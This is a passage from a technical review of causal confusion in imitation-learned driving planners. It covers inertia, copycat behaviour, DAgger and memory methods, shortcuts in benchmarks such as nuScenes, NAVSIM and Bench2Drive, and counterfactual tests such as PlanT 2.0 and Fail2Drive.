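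The method needs variables that each describe one aspect of the scene, which pixels do not. For the games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a training method that encourages this separation. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's three variables together to see how much the separation mattered, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A street scene contains far more than a game of Pong. Trying a wrong setting might also make the car ignore pedestrians, so the trials would have to be run in a simulator. The researchers tested the method only on these artificial tasks.

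### Cars that do not restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* found a version of this problem without deliberately introducing it. Its planner received one camera image, a navigation command such as "turn right", and the car's speed. The planner had no memory, but speed partly reflects past actions. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always remains stationary in the next frame. The planner learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

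A calculation shows why an imitator might learn this rule instead of following the traffic light, even when the light is clearly visible. Suppose the recordings contain 300 frames of driving through a green light for every 300 frames of waiting at a red one. The expert brakes in 299 of the waiting frames and accelerates in the last, when the light has changed. Suppose also that the planner classifies the light correctly in 99% of frames.

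Without the speed as an input, the planner's best rule is to go when the light looks green, which gives about six wrong actions in 600 frames. With the speed, it makes fewer errors by braking if the car is stationary and accelerating if it is moving. This rule is wrong once in 600 frames, when the car should have set off, so the planner has a lower error but never leaves the junction. Using the light as well does not help, because among the stationary frames in which the light looks green, about three are misread red lights for every one that is really green, and braking remains the better guess.

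The researchers measured inertia on NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark in which a drive fails if the car collides or runs out of time. They attributed a failure to inertia if the planner had not tried to accelerate for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained planners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of data. But all the recordings came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra hours added little variety.

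As a remedy, they made the network also predict the car's speed from the same image features it used for driving. They wanted those features to include visual signs of an appropriate speed, such as free space ahead or a curve, so that the planner would depend less on the measured speed. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Both inertia and collisions lower these figures, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better restarting. The researchers still saw cars fail to restart and do not consider the problem solved.

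A planner can also avoid inertia by accelerating more, at the risk of more collisions. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, demonstrated the extreme case with a car that always drove at constant speed. It never got stuck but collided in 71% of drives. They therefore reported both rates for their own planner. In the CARLA town where they had collected the training data, one earlier planner got stuck in 40% of drives and collided in 25%, and another got stuck in 42% and collided in 35%. Theirs got stuck in 6% and collided in 14%.

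The method compresses a map of the surrounding vehicles into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values help predict the expert's speed. It kept only two, both mainly about the vehicle ahead. Yet a version that kept all 128 did almost as well, with 4% inertia and 18% collisions, so the causal selection explains little of the improvement. A more likely reason is that both versions chose the target speed from the positions of other vehicles, without the car's own speed as an input.

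The test for causes is valid only if the data contain everything that influences the expert. Samsami and colleagues left out the state of the traffic lights because another car was usually in front when the vehicle was near a light. This may have been harmless in their busy simulated towns, but a planner that learns to stop at lights by following the car ahead relies on another spurious correlation.

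### Copying the previous action

A planner that receives past images can work out the last action from them and repeat it, as well as associate low speed with standing still. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this repetition the copycat problem. For example, an expert waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A planner that always repeats the expert's last action predicts every step correctly except the one at which the expert switches from brake to accelerator. When the planner controls the car, it repeats its own last action instead, so it keeps braking after the light turns green and never moves.

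Wen and colleagues expected copying to occur when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can recover them from its inputs. They looked for it in six simulated robot tasks, where they hid the robot's velocity and gave the imitator the last two observations, from which it could infer how the robot was moving. Then they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. If the imitator was copying, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

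The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator's actions and 0.0086 for the expert's. Imitators whose actions were especially predictable compared with the expert's tended to earn less reward. This is weaker evidence, because a robot that is stuck for any other reason also produces predictable actions, and some of the two-legged "cheetahs" never started moving.

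Chuang and colleagues found the same pattern in CARLA with planners that received the current image and the six before it. In one drive, the planner stopped for a pedestrian and never set off again. In another, it crossed an intersection and then failed to stop behind a vehicle. When they replaced the past images with copies of the current one, 41% of decisions to keep driving changed to decisions to stop.

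### Causal confusion or covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept these observations but dispute the causal explanation. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between a planner's inputs in training and its inputs in use. In driving, the planner produces this difference itself, because a small mistake leads to a situation the expert seldom visited, where the planner is more likely to make another.

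One objection to the causal account is that a confounder misleads only if it is hidden. In the experiments that added the previous action to the input, the data contained both the previous state and the previous action. If the inputs include everything that influenced the expert, the probability of an action given those inputs is the same whether one observes them or sets them by hand. Ordinary imitation would then find the right planner, given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to express the expert's rule. On this view, the failures come from too little data or an unsuitable network. The remaining errors are especially harmful because the network relies on a feature that its own actions change.

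Spencer and colleagues restate a result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitator's error rate in the situations the expert visits, and let $T$ be the number of decisions in a drive. If $J$ counts the decisions that differ from the expert's, then the imitator $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\epsilon.$$

The square appears because there are $T$ opportunities for a first mistake, and each may cause up to $T$ later mistakes. If the planner could recover from every mistake, the bound would be $T\epsilon$. For a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 360 wrong decisions with the square and 0.6 without it. These are worst cases, but they show how a planner with an excellent open-loop score can still drive badly.

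The right remedy depends on what the network can represent and which situations the expert visited. If the network can represent the expert's rule exactly, developers should collect more data and use a sufficiently flexible network. If it cannot, but the expert occasionally visited every situation the planner will meet, a simulator is enough. Developers can let the planner drive in the simulator, see which situations it meets, and give more weight to the demonstrations that resemble them. If the planner reaches situations the expert never visited, only further help from the expert can guarantee good performance.

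The causal account suggests removing the misleading input, or intervening to identify it. It also predicts that adding information can make a planner worse, and that more recordings may not help if they contain the same correlation.

Spencer and colleagues support their view by showing that plain imitation can work very well on the standard simulated tasks. With 25 demonstrations, it achieved a reward of −107.8 on MountainCar, compared with the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554. They also repeated earlier experiments in which imitation had failed, including those on causal confusion, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. This suggests that some of the original failures were avoidable. However, plain imitation left no room for improvement on these tasks, so they had no test for their own remedy.

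More data made the inertia problem worse, but this does not clearly favour the causal account, because Spencer and colleagues would not expect more data to be enough in those experiments either. The scripted expert knew the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians, while the imitator had one camera and so could not have represented the expert's rule exactly.

The two accounts also agree about hidden causes. Spencer and colleagues concede that imitation can fail, however much data there is, if something that influenced the expert is missing from the data. Recordings of human drivers contain many such influences, such as a passenger who wants to stop for bread. For a company training a planner on these recordings, whether a given fix works in closed loop probably matters more than what the problem is called.

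### Asking the expert again

The best-known remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers train a planner, let it drive, and record the situations it gets into. An expert then labels each situation with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the planner. They repeat this until it drives well enough.

Under both accounts, DAgger should help, so its success cannot settle the dispute between them. DAgger adds cases in which the planner has been braking and the expert would accelerate, which weakens the correlation between successive actions. It also makes the training data more like the situations the planner actually meets.

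An imitator's performance depends heavily on the number of questions put to the expert. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, an imitator of a two-legged walking robot earned a reward of 592 with plain imitation, 701 after 100 questions and 2,170 after 1,000, compared with the expert's 2,428. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, DAgger needed hundreds of questions to overcome the added previous action on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, while searching over the switches took far fewer questions.

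In their driving experiments, Chuang and colleagues let DAgger query an expert 150,000 times. In dense traffic, the average number of successful drives out of 100 rose from 34.1 to 42.7 in the training town and fell from 15.3 to 12.0 in a new town, though the fall is within the variation between training runs. The expert was a program that could answer instantly. A human would have to say how hard to brake or steer in a car that does not respond to the answer, which Spencer and colleagues describe as cognitively difficult. The partly trained planner also has to get into a bad situation before anyone can tell it how to recover, so public roads are a poor place to collect the answers.

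### What a planner loses without history

Removing past inputs is a much simpler remedy, and the results from Grand Theft Auto V seem to favor it. However, Chuang and colleagues found the opposite in CARLA. In dense traffic, planners given one image completed an average of 13.1 out of 100 drives, compared with 34.1 for planners given seven images.

The difference probably comes from what the history contained. In Grand Theft Auto V, the history was only the path of the planner's own car, which reveals its past actions but little about other road users. The past images in CARLA also showed how other road users were moving. Chuang and colleagues also withheld the car's speed from all their planners, so a planner with one image could not tell whether its own car was moving. Wen and colleagues likewise found that a second observation improved the reward in five of their six tasks, even though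 it allowed copying.

Memory also matters when a parked van hides a pedestrian. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds that a pedestrian might be out of sight, and a planner without memory has no information about the pedestrian that would make it slow down. Removing past inputs can therefore prevent unsafe dependence on them but also remove information the planner needs to drive safely.

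Developers have also tried dropout, which randomly blanks out past inputs during training so that the planner cannot rely on them completely. This helped somewhat on MountainCar and Hopper, where the misleading input was the added previous action. It did little in CARLA, where the number of successful drives in dense traffic was 35.6 with dropout and 34.1 without. In the tasks of Wen and colleagues, dropout reduced the reward in five cases out of six. Blanking out a past image removes useful information along with the misleading part.

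### Removing only the copied action

Wen and colleagues tried to stop an imitator from relying on the previous action. They divided it into an encoder, which turns observations into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. They trained a third network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the features, and trained the encoder to prevent this.

Removing all information about the previous action would also have removed information useful for predicting the next one, because the two are usually similar. The adversary was therefore also given the correct next action. Training then pushed the encoder to remove only the information specific to the previous action, not what the two actions had in common. With an additional limit on how much information the features could carry, the walking robot's reward rose from 592 to 1,296.

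Held-out error again predicted performance poorly. On Hopper, the imitator with the adversary alone had about ten times the error of plain imitation in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned a reward of 683, compared with 293 for plain imitation.

The adversarial method did not transfer well to camera images. In CARLA it completed 31.2 drives out of 100 in dense traffic, slightly fewer than plain imitation with history. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adversarial training with such large inputs. Their alternative uses one network for memory and another for driving. The memory network receives the past images and predicts the change in the expert's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. Because the action usually hardly changes, this network has to learn to detect what makes the expert act differently. The driving network receives the current image and the memory network's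 features, but its training cannot change those features.

This raised the number of successful drives in dense traffic from 34.1 to 52.0, more than DAgger achieved. In a new town, the number rose from 15.3 to 25.7. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the past images with copies of the current one, 16% of decisions changed to stopping, down from 41%.

In one control experiment, they trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which it was supposed to discard. The planner still completed 47.0 drives, with a standard deviation of 5.1. This version should have done badly if the benefit came mainly from removing the previous action. Some of the benefit probably came from giving the current image its own network.

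### Selective memory

More recent planners often store earlier plans as well as past images. In *MomADv2*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such memories become misleading when the situation or the navigation command changes. Their planner keeps an internal representation of each recent plan and reuses only those from the same continuous drive with the same command, such as "left" or "straight". It matches each reused plan with the current candidate plan it most resembles, gives less weight to older and less similar plans, and limits how far memory can change the current plan.

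The memory stores the version from before memory influenced it. Otherwise, an error in the memory could affect the next plan and be stored again in a stronger form.

Song and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on nuScenes without changing the rest of the planner. They measured how often the path planned for the next six seconds would have led to a collision.

| Memory | Average collision rate |
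|---|---|
| None | 0.92% |
| All recent plans, without selection | 1.01% |
| Plans with the same command | 0.89% |
| Full selection | 0.76% |

Performance was best with selected memory, lower with no memory, and lowest with unselected memory. On another benchmark, NAVSIM, the overall score rose from 88.2 with one stored plan to 89.9 with four, then fell to 87.7 with eight.

The collision comparison was open-loop, so the planner's mistakes did not affect its later inputs. Planners can also score well on nuScenes using ego status alone. In closed loop on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, the new planner completed 24.2% of routes successfully, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor. But it also had a new component that corrects the planned path, so the improvement can't be attributed to memory alone.

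The selection rules also keep some harmful memories. In the earlier example, the car has just slowed for a cyclist who has since turned off. The command is still "straight" and the drive is continuous, so the stored plan to slow down passes both checks. It will also closely resemble any current candidate plan that involves slowing down. The rules are better suited to cases where the route changes than to cases where the reason for braking has gone.

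### When the target contains the input

Stored plans raise a further problem if a network learns to correct them. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with robot arms in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They leave a large pretrained model unchanged and train a small network to add a correction to its actions. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the small network learns from the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the large model's planned action $a_b$.

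It seems natural to show the small network the action it is supposed to correct. But if $\Delta(a_b, o)$ is its correction, given that action and the observation $o$, then its error is

$$\Delta(a_b,o) - (a_h - a_b) = \big[a_b + \Delta(a_b,o)\big] - a_h.$$

The right-hand side is the error of a network that imitates the operator from scratch. The small network receives the large model's action as an input, so it can subtract that action and supply a complete action of its own. Guo, Dong and colleagues conclude that no amount of data removes this shortcut, because it is an exact solution of the training problem. They distinguish it from inertia and copying, where the speed or the previous action helps to predict the target but is not a term in it.

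The equation shows that the two training problems are equivalent, but a powerful network with enough data could still imitate the operator successfully. The problem is that a small network has to learn the whole task, including the parts the large model could already do, from only a few corrections. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a correction network that received the large model's intended action lowered the rate to 40%, while adding one that received only the size of the intended movement raised it to 95%.

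The algebra of Guo, Dong and colleagues applies to any planner that learns to correct its previous plan while receiving that plan as an input, although they did not test a vehicle. It is also relevant to the memory network of Chuang and colleagues, whose target is $a_t - a_{t-1}$ and whose input images reveal much of $a_{t-1}$. A sufficiently flexible network could predict the whole next action and subtract the previous one, which it would have to retain. When Chuang and colleagues tried to recover the previous action from the memory features, the squared error was 0.075, compared with 0.048 for plain imitation with history. The previous action was harder to recover, but the features may still have contained it.

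## What benchmark scores show about reliance on speed, history and place

Researchers compare planners on benchmarks, which are shared sets of driving scenes with a fixed scoring method. They can also use a benchmark to test for hidden dependence by withholding information that driving should require, such as the camera images, and checking whether the score falls. If it hardly falls, a good score on that benchmark is no evidence that a planner uses the information.

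### Planning without cameras

The nuScenes dataset contains about 1,000 scenes, recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore with cameras and lidar (laser scanners). In its usual open-loop test, a planner outputs a path for the next three seconds. The L2 error is the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions. The collision rate measures how often the car would overlap another road user in the recording if it followed the plan.

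*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tests AD-MLP, a small network that plans a path without any images. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two well-known camera-based planners. Its collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference is two or three of 4,819 samples. The paper calls AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

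The model's success came partly from the command it was given. Following common practice, the researchers derived the command from the recorded future, so "turn left" meant that the car moved more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds. The command therefore contained part of the answer. Without the command, the model's error was 0.35 m.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that AD-MLP also receives the past path, which a human driver produced and which the planners they compared did not use. They removed that input, leaving only ego status and the command, and called the result Ego-MLP. They also tested UniAD and VAD with and without ego status, and a rule that continues straight at the current speed.

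| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The camera-based planners matched Ego-MLP on the two usual scores only when they also received ego status. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, so continuing the current motion is usually right. Li and colleagues added the last column because the usual scores barely penalise a path that leaves the road. In that column, Ego-MLP does worse than both camera-based planners with ego status.

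An average over such data can also lead developers to reject useful perception. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner of their own to recognise the road map, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns make up only about 13% of the test, so the overall rate rose, and a developer who looked only at that rate would have removed the map recognition.

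### Blank images and false speeds

Ego-MLP's score is evidence about nuScenes. It does not show that VAD ignores its cameras, since two planners can reach the same score in different ways. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the trained VAD blank images. It could no longer detect any objects or lanes, yet its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m and its collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%. VAD evidently did not need camera images for most of its score.

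They then restored the images and falsified the speed. The error rose to 3.19 m with the speed halved and to 6.16 m with it set to zero. Li and colleagues consider such sensitivity a considerable safety risk, but this evidence is weaker than the result with blank images. Any feasible path must start from the car's current speed, so a sound planner given half the true speed would also plan a shorter path and miss the recorded positions. Raising the speed by half produced almost the same error as halving it (3.20 m), which is about what one would expect from a planner that relies on the speed it is given and has no other fault.

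### Harder benchmarks

AD-MLP's success depended on the test scenes as well as on open-loop scoring. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving, it had the highest L2 error of the planners tested and was also the worst in closed loop, with a success rate of 1%.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 220 routes, five for each of 44 kinds of traffic situation, such as a car cutting in. *iPad* (2025) gives the typical route length as about 150 m. The success rate is the share of routes that a planner completes without an infraction. The driving score is the average, over all routes, of the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. AD-MLP had a success rate of zero and a driving score of 18.1. Every route starts from a standstill, so a planner can't infer what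 to do next from the car's initial motion.

NAVSIM lies between open and closed loop. Its designers took recordings of real traffic and removed scenes that a planner could handle by holding its speed. The planner sees one moment of a recording and commits itself to a path for four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

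$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A crash for which the car is to blame reduces the score for that scene to zero. The second version, NAVSIM v2, lets other traffic react. It also asks the planner for a second plan, from artificial images that show the scene from places the car might have reached.

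A network given only ego status scores 66.4 on the first version of NAVSIM, while leading camera-based planners score above 93 and the recorded human drivers score 94.8. NAVSIM therefore seems to have removed most of the shortcut that AD-MLP exposed.

### Driving from memory of a place

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested a planner that had memories of a place but no current images. The planner was based on DrivoR, which compresses the camera images of each moment into 64 feature vectors. The researchers stored these vectors as memories for the drives in the training data, along with the car's locations, and trained the planner further to use them. During the test, they withheld the current images and gave the planner up to ten memories from other drives past the same spot. Most of the NAVSIM memories were recorded several weeks before or after the test drive,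 so they could contain the road layout, a pedestrian crossing or how crowded the place tends to be, but not a pedestrian who was crossing during the test drive.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Ego status only | Ego status and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

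On NAVSIM, a planner without camera input scored almost as well as one with it. Even in the NAVSIM v2 scenes with a red light on the route, it scored 49.9, against 50.3 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the planner without cameras stopped correctly for a crossing or a red light. In most of them, the recorded driver had already begun to brake, so the ego status already showed the braking. The crossing was in the planner's memory, and continuing to brake for four seconds was correct. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, which avoided collisions but modestly reduced its progress score, from 90.0 to 86.0.

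Replacing the memories with a detailed map gave a score of 86.6 on NAVSIM v1. The version with memories scored higher, possibly because they reflect local traffic patterns that no map contains, such as regular congestion.

These methods worked much less well on Bench2Drive. The memory planner completed 3.3% of the routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 36.7% for the planner with cameras. At junctions with traffic signals or other traffic control, the figures were 4.4% and 26.7%. But the memory planner completed all five routes in which another car joins a motorway ahead, because it had learned to slow down every time at that kind of merge, a habit tied to the place that produced the same result as reacting to the other car.

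This does not mean that the ordinary DrivoR had memorised its test locations. Löwens and colleagues checked by training the camera version without any data from Pittsburgh and testing it only there. Its NAVSIM v2 score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Withholding two simulated towns from Bench2Drive left the driving score almost unchanged, at 61.2 instead of 61.0. But even in an unfamiliar city, a planner can still use its current images to recognise a type of place and the objects usually found there. If Pittsburgh's signal cabinets look like those elsewhere, this check would not reveal a planner that brakes for them.

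### The history of a whole drive

NAVSIM is also a poor test of memory within a drive. The planner in *AR-WAM* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) stores features of past images and adds to them as each new image arrives. A standard NAVSIM query clears this store and refills it from four frames, so it cannot measure the effect of history carried from one decision to the next.

They therefore ran the planner through 138 complete recordings in their original order, almost ten hours of driving at two frames a second. In 32% of these frames, the recorded car moved less than a metre over the next four seconds, compared with 1.9% of frames in the standard test. NAVSIM's filter removes most frames in which the car is waiting, because a planner can handle them easily by continuing what it was already doing. But in earlier experiments, some planners failed to set off again after waiting.

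Luo and colleagues excluded the waiting frames from the scores to match the benchmark's mix of scenes. On the remaining 47,220 frames, the planner scored 91.5 with visual history and 90.7 when they retrained its final stage without it. Visual history helped a little, mainly by reducing collisions and near misses. These scores measure its ordinary usefulness but provide little evidence about harmful dependence, because the images still came from the recording, so the planner could never get stuck and its own mistakes never entered its visual history.

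A separate test by Luo and colleagues on nuScenes suggests that the filter may make planners trained on NAVSIM less accurate when the car is barely moving. In 635 samples, the recorded car moved less than a metre in three seconds. Assuming constant velocity gave an average error of 0.15 m on these samples. Three planners trained on the filtered data had average errors of 0.82 to 1.12 m, compared with 0.30 and 0.37 m for two trained on full recordings. The planners differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that the filtered data contained few examples of a car waiting, so the first three planned to move off.

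### Separating speed from the scene

One response to these findings is to change the network so that ego status can't dominate it. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that planners such as VAD mix ego status into their picture of the surroundings too early, which lets them plan without relying on the scene. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One proposes a plan from a picture of the scene built without ego status, while the other uses ego status and proposes a plan mainly from the car's motion. A third component combines the two plans.

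AdaptiveAD improved on VAD in every benchmark tested. On nuScenes, the L2 error fell from 0.61 to 0.47 m and the collision rate from 0.28% to 0.12%. (VAD's figures differ from those of Li and colleagues because Tang and colleagues retrained it.) The NAVSIM score rose from 81.2 to 86.4, and the Bench2Drive driving score from 44.4 to 49.5. The split accounts for only part of the improvement, since adding the two branches alone reduced collisions but slightly increased the L2 error. The later improvement in L2 error came from two additional training tasks and from giving the third component a summary of the scene to start from.

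It is much less clear that AdaptiveAD relies less on speed. When the researchers set the speed input to zero, VAD's L2 error grew by a factor of 9.1 and AdaptiveAD's by 8.7. On Bench2Drive both lost about 30 points of driving score. AdaptiveAD still did better than VAD because it had done better before the change. CausalVAD, which changes the training to remove confounding, shows the same pattern. Tang and colleagues report that its error grew from 0.54 to 4.80 m, a factor of 8.9, compared with 9.4 for the small version of VAD they built it on.

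The separation did help when the input speed was absurd. At a stated speed of 100 m/s (360 km/h), VAD's error was 14.9 m and AdaptiveAD's was 5.1 m. But a car that reports this speed in city traffic has a broken sensor, which ISO 26262 covers. The concern under ISO 21448 is that the model relies too heavily on a correct speed, for example when the car is moving steadily and an obstacle appears, and a test with a false speed does not reproduce that situation.

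### What each kind of score can detect

RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, can run the same planners in several ways, so researchers can use it to compare scoring methods directly. Löwens and colleagues used it to run 14 NAVSIM scenes, first in open loop and then in closed loop, and 21 tests with artificially inserted road users.

| RealEngine test | Cameras | Ego status only | Ego status and memory |
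|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 86.6 | 65.6 | 87.1 |
| Closed loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| Inserted road users | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |

In open loop, the planner with memory did as well as the one with cameras. In closed loop, the planner with memory fell behind because, after the first step, its ego status came from its own driving rather than the human driver's. With inserted road users, it scored below even the planner without memory. The samples are small, but they suggest that memory of a place can make a planner perform worse when something unusual happens there.

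An open-loop score can therefore reveal a dependence that produces wrong plans in recorded situations common enough to affect the average, but not one that becomes harmful through the planner's own actions.

NAVSIM's score is a better guide to driving ability than L2 error. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The two benchmarks' rankings of eight planners had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. L2 error correlated only weakly with the Bench2Drive driving score among seven planners (−0.36, where −1 would be ideal). NAVSIM's collision score predicted the driving score less well than its progress score did (0.45 against 0.83), partly because all eight planners avoided nearly every collision on NAVSIM.

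However, all eight planners had cameras, so the correlation may not hold for a planner that scores well by other means. SafeDrive, one of the eight, scored 91.6 on NAVSIM and 66.8 on Bench2Drive. The memory planner of Löwens and colleagues, which drives without camera input, scored 91.1 and 34.7. A developer who saw only the NAVSIM scores could not tell which of the two lacked cameras.

Closed-loop scoring exposes such a planner only if the test requires it to react. On HUGSIM, another photorealistic simulator, the memory planner scored 32.2 and the camera planner 36.4, even though the simulated drives lasted up to 56 seconds. The 87 scenarios came from 12 mostly straight routes. Bench2Drive requires planners to react more, but its routes are short. *AdaWM* (2025) contrasts them with the 7 to 10 km routes of CARLA's own leaderboard, which planners rarely finish without errors. Short routes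 make it easier to tell which skill is missing, but a stored state that misleads a planner only after several minutes of driving will not cause a failure on a 150 m route.

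## Experiments that change the scene and watch the plan

When a planner brakes at a junction with a signal cabinet, a benchmark score cannot show whether it responded to the junction or the cabinet. An engineer can find out by removing the cabinet from the input, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the planner again. If the plan changes, the cabinet influenced it. This test intervenes directly on the planner's input, so it needs neither the adjustment formula nor a list of common causes.

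A thorough test changes both the parts of the scene that should affect the plan and the parts that should not. A planner that ignored its surroundings would pass every test that adds an irrelevant object, and a planner that stopped for anything unfamiliar would pass many tests with a new hazard.

### Cones and construction sites

Editing camera images convincingly is laborious. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids the problem by studying a planner that receives no images. The planner's input is a list of nearby objects taken directly from the CARLA simulator, plus a coarse road map, the route and the speed limit. Researchers can move or delete an object with one change to the list. Because the planner always receives the true positions, perception errors cannot cause a bad plan.

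PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. It is one of the strongest planners in CARLA, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive compared with the expert's 97.0.

A construction site in CARLA has a large warning sign with traffic cones behind it, and the expert steers around the site. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane or to the right of the planner's lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the sign in the lane but removed the cones, it planned to drive straight on. The planner had learned to change lanes for cones, wherever they were, and to ignore the sign.

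Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in CARLA's obstacles. If every construction site in the training data has cones and blocks the lane, a planner that changes lanes whenever it detects cones makes no errors on that data. The link between cones and a blocked lane is a global spurious correlation, so more recordings of the same scenarios would not expose it.

The expert's driving also varied too little. The expert always changed lanes in the same way, and the planner seems to have memorised the path. When the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle, the planner did not steer more sharply, and its planned path ran into the obstacle.

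In another test, the researchers took scenes in which oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle and rotated the car without moving it. At 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming traffic was still there. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, and the training data contain only successful manoeuvres, so a rotated car always meant a clear road in the training data. In closed loop, the planner's own steering rotates the car, much as its own braking turns on the brake light in the earlier thought experiment. The planner may therefore fail to stop for an oncoming car once it has begun to pull out.

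A scene and the planner's past actions can combine into a trigger. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the vehicle. The planner learned to slow down before it does, probably because the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario. But CARLA uses the vehicle's speed to decide when the parked car moves, so when the vehicle slows early, the parked car pulls out later. The vehicle then gets closer to the stationary car than it ever did in training. When they are less than 6 metres apart, the planner returns to 36 km/h and the cars collide.

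Removing an input can also create a new shortcut. The researchers withheld the car's own speed because including it had made the driving worse. When they raised the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They infer that the planner treats a high limit as a sign that the car is moving fast and needs more distance to brake. A car already moving slowly on a fast road may then stop slowing down, or even accelerate, to match the learned braking pattern.

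The official CARLA validation routes, which average 12.4 km, all lie in Town13. PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 on them when trained on data that included Town13 and 13.4 when trained without it. The score combines route progress with penalties for infractions. Progress fell only from 90.6% to 83.4%, so most of the loss came from infractions.

Gerstenecker and colleagues give two possible reasons for this fall, so it does not prove that the planner had memorised the town. Without Town13, the training data was less like the test. The second planner also learned from less varied driving, because almost 40% of the original data came from Town13 and the researchers replaced it by repeating data from other towns. A fairer comparison would have replaced Town13 with an equally varied new town.

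### The same changes in closed loop

The construction-site examples show the plan at single moments that the researchers chose by hand. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests planners as they drive through similar changes, using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a change such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a construction site in the next lane.

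The average success rate of seven learned planners was 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. An expert with rules for the new situations succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes and 97.0% of the unchanged ones, so the changed routes were still drivable.

Closed-loop tests confirmed that PlanT 2.0 relies on cones. A combined measure of its driving score and success fell from 100 to 0 when construction sites had no cones. It also swerved widely for a single mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, probably because cones usually stand there.

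Other planners relied on different parts of the site. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the warning sign. SimLingo, which uses one camera and a language model, fell from 76 to 56. A list of triggering conditions for PlanT 2.0 would therefore have been a poor guide to the other two, although all three learned to drive in CARLA.

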